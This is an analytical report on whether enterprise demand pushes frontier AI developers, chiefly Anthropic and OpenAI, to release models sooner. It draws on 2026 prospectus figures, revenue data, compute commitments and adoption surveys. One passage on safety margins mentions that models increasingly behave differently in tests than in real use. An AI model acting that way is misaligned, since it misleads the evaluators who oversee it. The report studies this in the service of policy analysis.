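# Business customers and the speed of frontier AI releases

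## How companies buy frontier models, and how their demand could change release dates

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train them and sell access to individuals, businesses and public bodies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of 2026 in a prospectus it filed that October for a stock-market listing. About 80% of that revenue came from enterprise customers who pay by usage, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

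Revenue on this scale could let customers influence when a developer puts a model on sale and how much testing it does first. Developers have reason to hurry if customers are eager for the newest model, but to take more care if customers fear costly failures. Which effect is stronger depends partly on how companies buy models.

### Routes of sale

The simplest way for a business to buy access to a frontier model is directly from the developer. The business opens an account, and its programmers send requests to the model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The developer charges for each token, a short piece of text that the model processes or produces.

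Many companies already rent their computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft and prefer to buy a model there too. Sacra, a research firm, lists Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as platforms that offer Claude. Cloud marketplaces accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). The cloud company collects the customer's payment and keeps a cut, which was about 16 cents on the dollar in 2025. That figure comes from 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, which cites Reuters' account of an earlier, confidential draft of the prospectus. Amazon and Google also supply Anthropic with computing power and compete with it. They own stakes in the company too, according to Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026). A platform that carries several developers'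 models lowers a customer's switching cost, meaning the money, time and reliability the customer loses by moving to another model.

A business can also get a model inside another firm's software. For example, the maker of an accounting program can buy access from a developer or a cloud company and build the model into its product. The accountants who use the program may never have chosen a model, so one decision by a software maker can determine which model thousands of people use. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* raises the possibility that Anthropic will use its new capital to buy software companies, embed Claude in their products and shut out other models. Demand is already concentrated, with two customers, unnamed in the draft prospectus, each supplying 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025.

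### From trial to renewal

Suppose an insurer wants a model to read claims and draft replies. It begins with a trial on its own files. In a survey Fortune (2026) published in March, business operators wanted to see a product work on their actual data, "messy and distributed as it is", before committing. They had almost no tolerance for errors in finance, legal work and compliance.

If the trial goes well, the insurer's security and legal staff take over. They ask, among other things, where customer data will go and whether the developer may train on them. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, asked university staff which factors they consider at the same step. The security of institutional data and compliance with data laws were each named by 86%, and the use of their data to train models by 77%. Only 30% named algorithmic bias. The market-research firm IDC (2026) finds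 similar concerns among companies, where worries about security, audit and regulation significantly slow buying decisions.

The contract then sets the price and the terms of exit. Kahn reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers without long-term commitments, who can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. The company has been trying to change this by offering cheaper tokens to customers who accept multi-year deals with a fixed minimum spend. The insurer may also choose version pinning, which keeps its product on one model version after newer ones appear, so that the model keeps behaving as it did when the insurer tested it.

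Renewal depends on people as much as on performance. In Fortune's survey, an internal champion often decided whether a tool was renewed the first time, and many respondents doubted that they would renew even tools they used daily. Formal checks are rarer at this stage. Of the institutions in the EDUCAUSE poll that had procurement processes for AI, just over a third kept reviewing products after buying them. Buyers therefore scrutinize products most before first signing a contract, but if they pay by use, they can move their spending at any time afterwards. If demand for the newest model hurries developers, it probably does so mainly through customers who have already completed the security review and can shift their spending within days.

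### Time to release and safety margin

Time to release is the time between a model being ready inside the developer and its going on sale to customers in general. The end date is fairly easy to establish. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of models whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, proposes that release records track four milestones: announcement, hosted availability, weight availability and deployment by particular kinds of user. The Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and opened hosted access to it on July 16, 2026, then released the weights eleven days later. Some developers also have a stage in which only selected organisations get the model, so anyone comparing dates has to use the same stage for every model.

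The start is much harder to determine. All four milestones normally fall on or after the announcement, and the company may already have been using the model internally for some time by then. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed that it used its Mythos model widely in-house during the later stages of development. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a model can also be used only internally for its whole life, in which case there is no release to time. An analyst could count from the end of training, the first internal use or the last change to the model, and would get a different answer each time.

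How long a finished model waits for release is also different from how often new models come out. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026, about four times the $2.4 billion it cost to serve customers. If customers' payments finance faster research, they will speed up AI development and new models will come out more often, even if each finished model waits just as long to go on sale and safety tests are no shorter.

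Safety margin means the testing time, safeguards and caution that a developer keeps beyond the minimum it could release with. Possible measures are the days of testing before sale, the safeguards active at launch, and how a model's test results compare with the limits the developer has set for itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, reports that twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage risks. None of these three measures shows the margin directly, because the minimum is a matter of judgement. Days are also a poor measure of how much testing was done. Models now more often behave differently in tests than in real use, according to the report, so a longer test may find little more, while better tools may fit more testing into a week.

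Outsiders rarely have even these proxies. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) found no standard procedure for reporting on the models that developers use internally. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires quarterly summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a description of how a model has been used in development and oversight. Neither specifies what developers should disclose about internal models or what they should make public. Developers also have a commercial reason to stay silent, since such details could alert competitors to a new training run well before release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) concludes that choices inside the company determine which systems reach the public and when,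 and that outsiders cannot examine those choices.

### Four links from demand to risk

Bengio and colleagues state the general trade-off. Competing companies may have to choose between releasing faster and investing in risk reduction, and a developer that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. The hypothesis that business customers drive this choice is narrower. It needs four links:

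1. Developers depend on revenue from business customers.
2. Business customers reward newer, more capable models.
3. Developers therefore release models sooner than they otherwise would.
4. Sooner release thins the safety margin.

Each link is a premise for the next, so the conclusion follows only if all four hold. If each link has an 80% chance of holding, and the links are independent, there is about a 41% chance that all four hold (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). If any link fails, safety margins may still be thin for some other reason, but business demand would not have thinned them in this way.

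The first link, dependence on business revenue, looks sound for Anthropic at least, though it would be weak for a developer that could live on other money. Anthropic held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, as Rijo reports, which could carry it through a long spell of poor sales. But it has committed at least $475 billion to future purchases of cloud computing, much of it payable whatever customers do, and its backlog (revenue contracted but not yet delivered) is only about $10.8 billion. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," the company wrote in the prospectus.

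Customers might still not reward new models. A company that has pinned its product to an older version brings the developer no extra revenue when a new one is released. New models are also not always better than old ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to users' dislike of several recent Claude models and to a strong competing model from OpenAI. If that reading is right, customers were rewarding quality, and a rushed release would have been a poor way to win them.

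Strong demand might also leave the release date unchanged. A chip shortage can delay a model regardless of demand, and a developer can meet demand with a different product. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep their base models to themselves and sell cheaper, distilled models trained to imitate them. An earlier release also does not reduce safety if the developer begins testing earlier, assigns more people to it or launches with stricter safeguards. This is the hardest link to check because outsiders cannot see the safety margin.

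### The opposite hypothesis

The same customers might make models safer. A bank whose AI assistant misleads a client or leaks account data pays for the mistake in compensation, fines and lost business, so it has reason to prefer the supplier whose model fails less. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) sets out a formal version of this argument, in which firms that bear safety costs are willing to pay the model's provider for extra safety training. If this hypothesis is right, a developer that skips careful testing loses sales.

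The argument covers only the buyer's own losses. Much of the harm that frontier models could do would fall on third parties, who are neither the developer nor its customer. Bengio and colleagues give the example of non-consensual intimate imagery, whose victims suffer harm that the product's price doesn't reflect. The EDUCAUSE figures are consistent with this limit, since university buyers attended to the security of their own data nearly three times as often as to bias, which mostly hurts students and applicants. However, EDUCAUSE itself offers a different explanation, citing opaque contract terms and a lack of AI literacy.

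Both hypotheses could be true at once. Business demand might lead to better data protection and fewer wrong answers, but also to the earlier sale of a model that helps criminals break into other people's computers.

### Rival causes of speed

Developers also have reasons other than customer demand to release models quickly, and release dates alone are not enough to tell which reasons mattered. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) lists seven launches in under three months of 2026: DeepSeek V4 Preview on April 24, Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19, Claude Fable 5 in June, Claude Sonnet 5 on June 30, GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Kimi K3 and Grok 4.5 both on July 16. Customer demand could produce such a cluster, but so could developers responding to one another's launches, or several teams reaching similar results at about the same time because they use similar chips and methods.

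| Possible cause | How it could hasten release | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Large accounts move their spending to the best model on offer | Dates follow lost contracts and customers' deadlines; business channels get the model first |
| Prestige and talent | A lead in public rankings attracts researchers | Launches follow rivals' launches even where few businesses would buy the model |
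| Investors | A funding round or share listing goes better after a success | Launches bunch before fundraising, whatever the state of sales |
| Consumers | Subscribers change to a better app | The consumer app gets the model first; developers with few business customers move just as fast |
| National rivalry | Governments want their own country's developers ahead | Dates respond to state decisions and foreign launches |
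| Technical progress | Models become ready more often | Releases become more frequent while time to release stays the same |

There is some evidence for several of these. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* said that models become public partly because of economic pressure to commercialise, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about capabilities. Only the commercial pressure has much to do with customers. However, half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected developers to keep models capable of AI research internal, while a fifth expected public release. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to use AI to speed up AI research, with a warning that the company will lose to competitors if it fails. On this reading, Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Forrester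 expects investors to press Anthropic to use its capital after the listing. Bengio and colleagues observe that governments increasingly treat AI as economically and strategically important.

The causes overlap, so they probably can't be separated cleanly. Investors care about sales growth, for instance, so pressure from them may indirectly reflect customer demand. The best evidence would come from inside a developer, such as the minutes of a launch decision or a sales team's list of accounts lost while a model was still in testing. Without such records, researchers could compare how two developers with different mixes of customers respond to the same rival's launches. If the developer that relies on business contracts regularly brings its own releases forward and the other does not, business demand becomes the more likely explanation.

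### The customer's place in the race

Accounts of a race between AI developers can easily leave out customers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI. One was "competitive dynamics", which the study defined, without mentioning buyers, as competition by AI developers or "state-like actors" who rapidly develop and deploy systems for strategic or economic advantage. The experts placed it among the five most severe risks and gave it a 16.6% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if present practices continue. Saeri and colleagues explain that a developer that slows down for safety puts itself at a direct competitive disadvantage, while society at large gets the benefit. But a rival can take market share only if customers move to it, so customers cause at least part of that disadvantage.

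Business customers' influence on release dates is hard to see. Contracts are private, and many purchases go through an intermediary. At the end of 2025, Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic, according to 龙. Customers also don't have to ask for faster releases. They can send their requests to another model, and the developer sees usage fall in the weeks after a competitor's launch. An executive who then blames competition for an early release may be describing lost customers, but an outsider would need the sales records to know.

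## How much of AI company and cloud revenue comes from business customers

The first of the four links between business demand and risk is the easiest to check. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to disclose its finances beforehand. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus of October 26, covered results up to June. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed a week later and added the third quarter. OpenAI does not plan to list until 2027 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*), so its figures come from statements to investors and press reports.

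### Run rate and booked revenue

Reports on AI companies use two measures of sales. Booked revenue is what a company earned in a finished period under accounting rules. Run rate is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, for example one month's sales times twelve. In a fast-growing company, the run rate is much higher than booked revenue. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. The company booked only about $4.6 billion that year because sales in most months were far below December's.

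Run rates are also less reliable than booked revenue, so booked revenue is preferable where it exists. In late September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Six weeks later, OpenAI told investors that the figure was about $50 billion at the end of September. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes the gap of roughly $20 billion partly to different accounting.

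| Period | Anthropic, booked | Anthropic, run rate at end | OpenAI, booked | OpenAI, run rate at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | – | – | about $1bn |
| 2024 | about $0.4bn | $1bn | – | – |
| 2025 | $4.6bn | $9bn | – | about $21bn |
| First quarter 2026 | $4.7bn | over $27bn | about $5.7bn | – |
| Second quarter 2026 | $11.6bn | – | $6.7bn | – |
| Third quarter 2026 | $17.0bn | – | $10bn | about $50bn |
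| October–November 2026 | – | about $80bn (October) | – | about $50bn (November) |

Some of these entries are calculations from published growth rates and totals: Anthropic's bookings for 2024 and run rate in early 2026, and OpenAI's run rate at the end of 2025 and bookings for the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's run rate for October is an estimate from Sacra's *Anthropic*, because the company left that figure blank in its November amendment.

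OpenAI's revenue was far ahead of Anthropic's until 2026. You and Bye credit OpenAI's early growth to ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Anthropic's later surge to coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision. These agents became good enough for wide use around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic first passed OpenAI in quarterly revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Dina (2026) points out in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that the comparison somewhat favors Anthropic, because Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

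Growth has been uneven at both companies. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. OpenAI's growth increased from 18% to almost 50% over the same quarters, but its run rate then stayed flat for two months. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts OpenAI's quarterly performance nearly 20% below the company's own projections. Executives at both companies have therefore recently seen their sales fall short while a competitor's sales accelerated.

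### The share that businesses pay

Customers who pay by usage supplied 79% of Anthropic's revenue, or $26.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions supplied the other 21%, according to Sacra. This split only roughly separates businesses from individuals, because a hobbyist can pay by usage and a law firm can buy subscriptions for its staff.

Account size is a better guide to the business share. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the twelve months to September 2026. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of total revenue, and very few individuals spend that much on AI. About 40 million smaller customers paid the rest, an average of roughly $230 each. Some of those are small firms, so the business share is probably somewhat above three quarters. That fits analysts' estimates from before the prospectus appeared, which were about 80% in Futurum Group's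 *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* and about 85% from InterCapital.

OpenAI has a much larger consumer business, with 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million subscribers. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November that businesses and consumers now each brought in half of revenue. Business sales had doubled in a quarter while consumer sales rose 20%, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*.

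These statements can be checked against the booked totals. If business sales doubled, consumer sales grew by a fifth and the total rose from $6.7 billion to $10 billion, then business sales must have risen from about $2.5 billion to $4.9 billion. That is 49% of the third-quarter total, which agrees with Friar's account. On the same assumptions, businesses supplied only about 37% of OpenAI's revenue one quarter earlier, but about three quarters of the growth since. OpenAI therefore depended on business customers more for its growth than for its current revenue, and investors in a loss-making company mostly pay for growth. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue.

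The first link is therefore strong for Anthropic and increasingly so for OpenAI. It is weaker for Google, which can pay for its models with advertising revenue.

### Coding tools and large accounts

Much of the business demand has come from software development. Anthropic (2025) announced in September 2025 that Claude Code, its own coding agent, was bringing in over $500 million a year, four months after its full launch. Other companies' coding products may have brought Anthropic more. Two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of its 2025 revenue, or about $550 million apiece. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) repeats a guess by some investors that these customers were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two tools that offer programmers a choice of AI models. If so, the two tools supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue that year, not counting Claude Code. The guess is plausible because both firms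 had publicly built Claude into their products, but neither they nor Anthropic had confirmed it.

Anthropic has since become less dependent on a few accounts. No customer supplied more than 10% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, though the five largest together supplied about 25%. Their share was 21% in the third quarter, which implies something near 29% in the first half. But these five customers still brought in about $8.3 billion over the nine months, nearly twice Anthropic's total revenue in 2025.

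The number of large accounts below the top five has also grown. More than 1,900 Anthropic customers spent over $1 million in the year to September, and about 250 spent over $10 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers, as a group, were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier.

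Customers who can increase their spending ninefold in a year can presumably also cut it quickly. Anthropic's backlog was $13.8 billion at the end of September, less than it had earned in the previous three months. Customers might cut back because of cost or because Anthropic competes with them. On cost, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies on their AI investments, which found that "the value didn't arrive". On competition, Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product. An earlier or better-tested release would have done little to keep Spellbook as a customer. Cursor has meanwhile built one of its models on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5.

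### What Anthropic told investors about safety and pace

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its prospectus, its directors have a duty to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by its conduct and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders therefore have little formal power to demand an earlier launch, and the directors can legally postpone a launch. They have no duty to do so, and a company that expects to raise more money still has to care what investors think.

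Safety may also help Anthropic win customers. Fortune (2026) attributed Anthropic's popularity with large companies partly to its focus on AI safety. Divesh Makan of the investment firm ICONIQ said in 2025 that business leaders found Claude reliable and "built on a trustworthy foundation", but this is weak evidence because his firm was leading an investment in Anthropic at the time. Buyers who value reliability may also be thinking of correct answers and uptime, which have little to do with catastrophic misuse. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains the company's lead mainly by its early focus on business customers, without relying on safety.

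Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. Strict enforcement would put that revenue, between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, at risk. Not all of that risk comes from safety rules, because customers can breach commercial terms without endangering anyone. Anthropic also warned that stronger safeguards can limit where it sells a model or delay a release. In its prospectus, it also mentions customers' objections to how it stores data from its Fable model, and purchases that may be lost or postponed because of its dispute with the Pentagon.

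In Mowshowitz's interpretation of the prospectus, Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of its industry did too, but would let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless of what others did. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic plays down in the prospectus how much it would sacrifice for safety, in order to look like a normal company. That judgment is based on tone, and a company has reason to stress profit to investors whatever it privately intends. Even so, the prospectus contains no promise to give up sales while competitors carry on.

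In the November amendment, Anthropic added that it may "imminently" reach a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for which safeguards its models require. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and Rijo explains that crossing it would trigger extra safety rules. This gives investors notice that the policy could start to constrain the company just as its research speeds up.

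Anthropic's prospectus discusses harm to the company more than harm to others, and *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) criticises it for this. The imbalance partly reflects the purpose of a prospectus, which is to warn people who might lose money on the shares. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus does mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and cautions that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. But the prospectus treats harm to third parties largely as something that could lead to lawsuits, regulation or lost business. Harm that leads to none of these would not show up in the company's accounts.

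### Computing commitments and the cloud companies' backlog

Anthropic's largest obligations are to its computing suppliers. An early draft of the prospectus put its spending commitments at $518 billion or more, 80% of which could not be cancelled, according to 程. By November the total was $895.4 billion, including leases and short-term deals. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, about $447.5 billion before 2031, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Google's cloud alone is to receive about $121.3 billion, $6.8 billion more than in the version filed a week earlier.

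Anthropic's computing bill for the next year is slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue ($67.8 billion), and contracts with customers cover only a small part of it. But Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale then raised about $79 billion. Together, those funds would cover the coming year's bill more than three times over. Ortutay expects Anthropic to run through its cash quickly unless it raises more. That seems right over five years, but for the next year the company has enough money to delay a model.

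Anthropic's spending commitments appear in its suppliers' accounts as backlog. The cloud companies cite backlog as evidence of demand for AI, so it matters how much of it comes from AI developers. Microsoft has disclosed this most clearly. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, it reported a commercial backlog of $625 billion and attributed about 45% to OpenAI, which left some $340 billion from all other customers. As of the end of that quarter, Amazon had a reported cloud backlog of $244 billion and Google had one of about $240 billion. Those totals are nearly a year old and new contracts will have changed them, but Anthropic's commitments are large in comparison. It has committed $121.3 billion to Google and, under an April 2026 deal, more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years.

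AI developers' contracts with cloud providers are poor evidence of what ordinary businesses want. When a bank pays Anthropic and Anthropic pays Google for the chips, the bank's money counts as revenue twice. The contracts also extend years beyond the bank's own plans, so they reflect what Anthropic expects banks to buy. And some of the money originally came from the supplier. InterCapital describes the April deal as an exchange in which Amazon promised up to $25 billion of new investment in Anthropic and Anthropic promised its spending in return.

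Cloud companies have many other business customers, and early in 2026 both Microsoft and Google told investors that demand for computing exceeded what they could supply. But a shortage isn't evidence of which customers are causing it, because chips that Anthropic or OpenAI reserves for training reduce the supply for everyone else, just as chips used by a hospital do.

### How commitments and shortages affect release dates

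Fixed commitments give a developer a reason to release early. If it has rented a data centre for five years, it pays the same rent whether the chips are busy or idle, so the revenue from each extra sale is almost all profit until the chips are fully used. If a new model would attract more work than the old one, each week of testing leaves chips idle that the developer is already paying for. The pressure rises as more capacity arrives, and Anthropic is due to receive large amounts before 2031.

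A developer's commitments to computing capacity create a need for sales, and releasing a model early is one of several ways to get them. The developer can also cut prices or hire salespeople, or it can use the chips for research instead. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recovery to lower prices and AI agents as well as to new models.

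Scarce computing capacity discourages early releases. A launch brings a rush of requests, and a developer with no spare chips must turn customers away, slow the service down or take machines from research. Larger models make the shortage worse. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens for Fable 5.1 and $4 for Opus 5.5, probably in part because Fable 5.1 needs more computing. If a developer's chips are already fully used, sales of a new model mainly replace sales of the old one, so the developer gains less from releasing it early.

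In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic met demand during a computing shortage by renting expensive extra capacity instead of rationing access. It spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice, about half of its total computing and infrastructure expense, although this "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. That spending, together with $2.0 billion in charges for matching employees' donations, turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. The accounts do not show whether Anthropic also held a model back, but they suggest that a shortage delays releases less than one might expect, as long as a developer can pay for extra chips and someone has them to rent.

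The balance between the two effects probably changes over time. While chips are scarce, a few more weeks of testing cost little in lost sales. Once the long-term capacity comes into service, the same delay leaves expensive machines underused. If business demand does reduce safety margins in this way, the effect should be stronger in the later 2020s than it was in 2026, unless demand grows faster than data centre capacity.

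### What a month's delay costs

Sacra estimates Anthropic's annual revenue run rate at $80 billion at the end of October 2026, or about $6.7 billion a month. A month's sales are not necessarily the cost of releasing a model one month late.

That figure is an upper bound on the revenue lost in that month, because it would be correct only if Anthropic sold nothing while the new model was delayed. Customers keep using the models already on sale, so Anthropic would lose only the additional revenue from the new model. If the new model would raise sales by 10%, the month's delay would cost about $0.7 billion.

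Recent growth gives another estimate. Anthropic's annual run rate rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, or $5 billion a month. Each $5 billion increase adds about $0.42 billion to monthly revenue. On the generous assumption that all of this growth came from new models and that a month's delay would have stopped it for a month, the company would have sold about $0.42 billion less that month, a sixteenth of the upper bound. If businesses supply about four fifths of revenue, they would account for about $0.33 billion of the loss.

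Several other things lower the cost. Some customers would postpone their purchases rather than cancel them. The company also spent about $1.7 billion a month on chips rented at short notice in the third quarter, and a month without a launch might let it rent fewer. New versions can also reduce revenue from existing work. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price reductions on new models, together with contractual discounts, reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

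A lasting loss of customers is the main thing that could raise the loss from a delay. If growth resumed after the delay but sales stayed $0.42 billion a month below where they would have been, the total loss would reach $6.7 billion after sixteen months. A manager who fears that departing customers will not return may therefore treat a one-month delay as costing far more than the sales lost that month. This fear is more reasonable where switching costs are high enough to keep customers with the rival they moved to.

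## Whether business customers reward the newest model

Business customers give a developer a reason to release a model sooner only if they will spend more on it, or will move their spending to a competitor while they wait. The evidence comes from surveys of technology managers and records of what companies pay. Investors in AI companies collected much of it, and firms that sell services to AI buyers collected most of the rest.

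### Two investors' surveys

Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm, publishes an annual report on business use of AI. The 2024 edition, quoted by Willison (2024), put OpenAI's share of the enterprise market at 34%, down from 50%, and Anthropic's at 24%, up from 12%. In mid-2025, Menlo surveyed 150 technical leaders at AI startups and large companies and found that Anthropic led with 32% of usage to OpenAI's 25% (BigDATAwire, *Menlo Ventures Report*, 2025). *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), based on Menlo's November survey of 495 American decision-makers, estimates that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%.

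Andreessen Horowitz, another venture-capital firm, found a different leader two months later. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) covered 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI's models were in live use, rather than testing, at 78% of these companies, and Anthropic's at 44%. OpenAI also received about 56% of the companies' spending on models.

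Menlo and Andreessen Horowitz each own a disclosed stake in the company that came first in their own survey. The results could differ even without bias, because the surveys measure different things. Menlo asks what share of a company's AI work runs on each model, weights the answers by the size of each application and checks the result against published finances, so an AI startup with a large bill counts heavily. Andreessen Horowitz's headline figure counts companies rather than money, and its survey left out AI coding startups, which use Anthropic's models heavily.

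Payment records suggest that both surveys could be roughly right. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, tracks which of its customers pay AI suppliers. *Anthropic's breakout month* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 35.9% of Ramp's customers paid OpenAI in January 2026 and 19.5% paid Anthropic. The ratio is just under two to one, as in the Andreessen Horowitz survey. OpenAI probably had more business customers at the time, while Anthropic earned more from the heaviest users.

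The two estimates of spending are harder to reconcile because OpenAI's share is twice as large in one as in the other. One estimate leaves out coding startups, which explains part of the gap. The large companies also expected Anthropic to receive only about 18% of their model spending in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*. Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's that spring, so either these executives misjudged how much their companies would spend on Anthropic or most of the growth came from other kinds of customer.

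### Ramp's payment data and the Census survey

Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 American businesses. It counts a business as an AI adopter in any month it pays for an AI product, so a single cheap subscription counts as much as a contract worth millions. Ramp identifies these payments from merchant names and the line items on receipts and bills. Anthropic overtook OpenAI on this measure in April 2026, by 34.4% to 32.3% (Axios, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, 2026), and led by 44.8% to 40.6% in October (Kharazian, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, 2026).

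Ramp acknowledges that the index misses free tools and staff who use personal accounts. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that the index also omits AI features inside other software. These gaps may be why only 4.5% of Ramp's businesses paid Google in January, though Menlo attributed about a fifth of model spending to Google. Ramp accepts as fair the criticism that its customers are more likely than other businesses to adopt AI. It also names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as partners for its data, but that gives it no obvious reason to favour one of them.

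A separate Ramp dataset measures spending instead of the number of customers. It comes from a token-spending tracker that Ramp developed with more than 1,300 businesses, according to *Ramp launches AI token spend tool for finance teams* (Bacudo, 2026). Ramp warns that these businesses do not represent all of its customers' AI spending.

| Survey or record | Sample | Date | Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
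|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | Enterprises | Published November 2024 | Market share | 24% | 34% |
| Menlo Ventures | 150 technical leaders at startups and large companies | Mid-2025 | Share of usage | 32% | 25% |
| Menlo Ventures | 495 US decision-makers at companies using AI | November 2025 | Estimated share of model spending | 40% | 27% |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 100 executives at very large companies | Published January 2026 | Companies with the supplier's models in production | 44% | 78% |
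| Ramp index | Over 85,000 US businesses | October 2026 | Businesses paying the supplier | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| Ramp token data | Businesses using Ramp's token tool | Week to October 23, 2026 | Share of token spending | 60.5% | 35.1% |

The US Census Bureau has no stake in any AI supplier, and its sample represents the whole country. Every two weeks it sends a survey to 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). The Bureau asks whether each business used AI "in any of its business functions" during the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked only about "producing goods or services", so older figures are not comparable. In the survey for the two weeks to November 1, 2026, 25.0% of businesses said yes, up from 17.3% a year earlier, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. By then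 the Bureau had changed the question again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. The new wording made little visible difference, since the rate in the last survey before the change was 24.6%.

Ramp's figure for October was 56.8%, more than twice the Census rate. The main reason is probably that the two cover different kinds of business. A two-person plumbing firm counts as much as a bank in the Census figure, and few such small firms use AI. Among businesses with 250 or more employees, the Census rate was 40.7%. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) also cites a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI. More than a third of those respondents worked at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

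### Upgrading, switching and using several suppliers

Adoption rates show only how many businesses could respond to a new model. Menlo's mid-2025 survey also found that, over the previous year, 11% of teams had changed supplier, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23% had done neither. Some teams had to upgrade because developers retire old models, so the 66% is weaker evidence of demand for new models than it first appears. The 23% may include both companies that deliberately stayed on a particular version and companies that never got round to testing a replacement.

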